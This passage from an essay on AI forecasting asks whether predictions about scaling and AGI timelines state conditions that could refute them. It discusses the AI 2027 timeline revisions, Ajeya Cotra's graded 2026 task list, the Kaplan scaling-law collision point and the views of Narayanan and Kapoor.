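The lower pace alone doesn't produce those dates. When the group published the scenario, its superhuman programmer was 23 months away. At 65 percent of the pace, that would take 35 months, until March 2028, and superintelligence would move to about May 2029. This calculation also ignores the scenario's main mechanism, in which AI speeds up AI research, so later progress need not be as slow as early progress.

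Much of the move to later dates came from a new forecasting model that the group released in December 2025. In it, the group lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before AI could fully automate programming.

The group later raised its estimate of the pace to "more like 75%" of the scenario's, and in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published that April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their dates earlier again. They now estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. At the 75 percent pace, the superhuman programmer would arrive in November 2027. By October, TheZvi's summary of the news was that timelines to recursive self-improvement "keep shrinking".

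The group does not appear to have stated a rule in April 2025 for how much a given grade would move its forecast. Its published model comes close to such a rule, because anyone can enter a new doubling time and see how the date changes. But the group can also change the model, as it did in December, and its members adjust the output by judgement.

The dates moved in both directions, which is still a good sign. If a forecaster's date slips by a year every year, readers can predict the next revision, so the forecaster should have made it already. Chollet, who had less reason to want AGI to come soon, shortened his timeline in 2025 when models began adapting to new problems.

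### Ten tasks for the end of 2026

In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra listed five tasks on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that AI probably couldn't do yet. She was about 80 percent confident that AI would be able to do each one by 31 December. She gave five harder tasks only a 20 percent chance.

She had graded her own forecasts before. In a forecasting survey a year earlier, she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark and underestimated the leading AI companies' annualized revenue. She expected it to reach $17 billion by December 2025, and it reached about $30.5 billion.

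Her latest published marking appears to be the August one in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). The right-hand column shows how her January wording applies to the evidence she cites.

| Task she expected AI to do | Her view on 13 August | By the January wording |
|---|---|---|
| Play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old, with little outside help | Done | Met |
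| Organize a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Not shown |
| Make a coherent four-minute video from a one-paragraph prompt | Not yet, but on track | Not shown |
| Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst that sell on the games shop Steam | Probably done | Likely, but no clear case from a single short prompt |
| Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad | Decisively done | Met |

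Several AI systems scored a perfect 42 points at the olympiad in July, so the result doesn't depend on which problem was hardest. The Pokémon result is also fairly clear. Claude Opus 4.7 finished one of the games in May after about 112,000 steps over several months, and a newer Claude model, Fable, finished another in June in about 50 hours.

The birthday party is more interesting because every part of it looks easy. Cotra asked two AI models to help with the marking. Fable answered that an agent had probably organized such a party but nobody had published the fact, while GPT-5.6 Sol answered that it probably hadn't happened. Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer, and suspected that an agent might manage it if someone spent more on preparation and computing than a child's party is worth. Her January rules limited spending on computing to about what a person would cost for the same work. Where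 a test was impractical, she would rely on friends who understand current systems. She and her friends therefore judge the results, although the tasks are concrete enough for others to disagree with them.

Among the harder tasks, she marked the wedding for 100 guests as "very clearly far" from done. Agents also fell well short of a top player's results in the card game Slay the Spire 2, and nobody had shown a festival-quality short film or an outstanding ten-hour game. She thought AI had completed the remaining task, a publishable mathematics paper, "in spirit". AI had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs that software could check, but several readers doubted that it could explain the work well enough to write the paper.

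Cotra concluded that AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted. Her case rests on how early in the year the successes came rather than on their number, which is less striking. If each easier task had an independent 80 percent chance of being done, all five would be done a third of the time, and three or fewer about a quarter of the time. Two or fewer would be surprising, with a 6 percent chance. One success among the harder tasks is what she expected.

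In January she had also put a 10 percent chance on the near-complete automation of AI research by the end of 2026. She would count this as achieved if the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25 percent. No company will run that experiment, so deciding whether the forecast came true will also require judgement.

In August she wrote that she should not "mechanically" raise such probabilities just because the smaller milestones had come early. She had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI, and people she respected had told her at the time that her predictions were too optimistic. Both are good reasons for caution. But in January she had not set a rule connecting the tasks to her larger forecasts, and without one, a proponent can raise the estimate after good results and explain away bad ones.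 She could have written, for instance, that she would halve her 10 percent estimate for the following year if AI completed fewer than three of the easier tasks.

### Has anyone said what would refute scaling?

The conditions so far line up like this.

| Who and when | Condition | Deadline | Promised revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gwern, May 2022 | China invades Taiwan | None | Give up forecasts of AGI by 2029 |
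| Amodei, November 2024 | Data, computing clusters or chips run short | 2026 or 2027 | Powerful AI comes later |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | No AGI while compute grows quickly | About 2030 | AGI may be far off |
| AI Futures, April 2025 | Progress departs from the scenario | End of 2027 | None stated |
| Patel, June 2025 | AI does his taxes; AI learns a job as people do | 2028; 2032 | None stated |
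| Cotra, January 2026 | Ten tasks | 31 December 2026 | None stated |

None of them would refute scaling. Proponents have, however, made more technical predictions that put it at greater risk.

The boldest criterion is in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the January 2020 paper by Kaplan, Amodei and colleagues that made the scaling laws famous. One of its fitted curves shows loss continuing to fall as compute grows, while another sets a lower limit on loss that depends on the amount of data. The paper calculates that the two would contradict each other at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, so at least one had to fail by that point. It conjectures that language models of this type might reach their best possible performance there.

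GPT-3 used about a third of the compute at the collision point. GPT-4, by outside estimates, used more than 20 times the compute at that point and was much better than GPT-3. By then, researchers at DeepMind had found that developers were training their models on too little data for their size, and had fitted a new law without the collision. So the original law failed roughly where its authors said it must, but the broader hypothesis survived because the DeepMind researchers found a better law. Their revision resembles the discovery of Neptune more than an excuse, since others could test the new law on new models.

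OpenAI made a similar prediction about an ability. While GPT-4 was still training, OpenAI's researchers forecast how well it would do on a set of programming problems, based on models that used at most a thousandth of the compute. The forecast was accurate, though outsiders have only OpenAI's word for when it was made. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin ask for this kind of advance prediction, but they also want researchers to register several measures beforehand.

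In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern also estimated from published graphs that models would master benchmarks such as WinoGrande, a collection of pronoun puzzles, by the time they had 10 trillion parameters. GPT-4 scored 87.5 percent on WinoGrande in 2023, compared with about 94 percent for people. OpenAI has never disclosed how many parameters GPT-4 has.

The other prediction, which Gwern called irresponsible, is about how much compute a model would need to predict text as well as people do. If GPT-3's loss of 1.73 was about twice the human level, the fitted curve reaches the human level at about 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, or some 7 × 10^29 operations. This would happen in 2027 if compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, as it had before 2020, or in 2038 if developers waited for the price to fall to about $1 billion. If compute doubles every six months, which is closer to the later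 trend, the date is around the end of 2030.

This gives the argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis* a refutation criterion, though Gwern didn't put it that way. If a model reached human-level loss and still couldn't do ordinary intellectual work, the step from prediction to intelligence would be wrong. Known training runs are still far too small to test this, and the figure is very uncertain. Patel's Skeptic thought an AI able to write a good scientific paper would need 10^35 operations, more than 100,000 times that figure (Patel).

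*larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, a reply to enthusiasts such as Gwern, suggests a nearer test. It argues that their usual case for scaling rests entirely on the observation that GPT-3 was meaningfully smarter than GPT-2. If so, a much larger model that was hardly smarter than its predecessor should count heavily against that case. Something like this may have happened in late 2024, and proponents responded in different ways.

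Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that larger models were gaining less on difficult benchmarks than their predecessors had, but he accepted that scaling was hitting a wall only "in a very narrow sense". He said techniques like those behind o3 meant scaling was continuing, because developers now also had to count the compute a model uses after training (quoted in Willison, 2024). A year later, Sutskever looked at much the same trend and announced the end of the "age of scaling". He told Patel the problem was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

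Neither man had said beforehand what the next large model would have to do, so one of them could call the result a continuation of scaling and the other could call it the end, though both expected models to keep improving. Clark's position was sensible as a forecast, given how well reasoning models did in 2025. But it came too late as a defence of the original hypothesis, because he widened the definition after the narrower version had disappointed.

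In *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, Gwern argues that "diminishing returns" should mean results worse than the known power laws predict, because each extra unit of compute has always improved results less than the one before. Companies could check this clear condition with every large training run, but they rarely publish the results. Meeting the condition would refute only the claim about loss.

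So conditions that could refute scaling are more common than the public debate suggests, at least where they concern loss or a single benchmark. Researchers need them to plan expensive training runs. The claim that scaling leads to AGI lacks such a condition. Claims about what happens at a particular scale can also be left unresolved. In 2022 Gwern predicted that the largest vision models would stop misclassifying adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause such errors. In 2025 Gwern noted that this was unproven and that researchers had abandoned the question, partly because they had turned to smaller models.

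### Narayanan and Kapoor by the same standard

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are skeptics of a different kind from Marcus. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, they argue that AI will take decades to change the economy because organizations adapt slowly. They also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

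They argue that people are already close to the limit of what anyone can do at these tasks. Much of what decides an election is unpredictable, so extra intelligence wouldn't help. Giving this reason makes the predictions more useful than a list of current failures, because an AI success would count against the reason as well as the prediction. But they set no deadline, named no judge and didn't say how large a margin would count as "meaningfully".

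Those gaps began to matter in June 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donors lose money, so this seems to count against Narayanan and Kapoor. They could answer that giving to a good cause you value isn't against your interest. A better test would have people say beforehand what they want to keep, then measure how often an AI and a trained person can persuade them to give it up.

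Narayanan and Kapoor also put a condition on their broader view in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a November 2025 article they wrote with Kokotajlo and other members of AI Futures. Both sides agreed that a strong form of AGI would not be a normal technology if developers built and deployed it in the near future. Narayanan and Kapoor would then have been wrong about the years ahead, but they would learn this only after it had happened, just as Aschenbrenner would learn only around 2030 that AGI was not close. An earlier sign would be more useful to both camps, such as a company that replaces a whole department with AI and still has no reason to rehire the people a year later.
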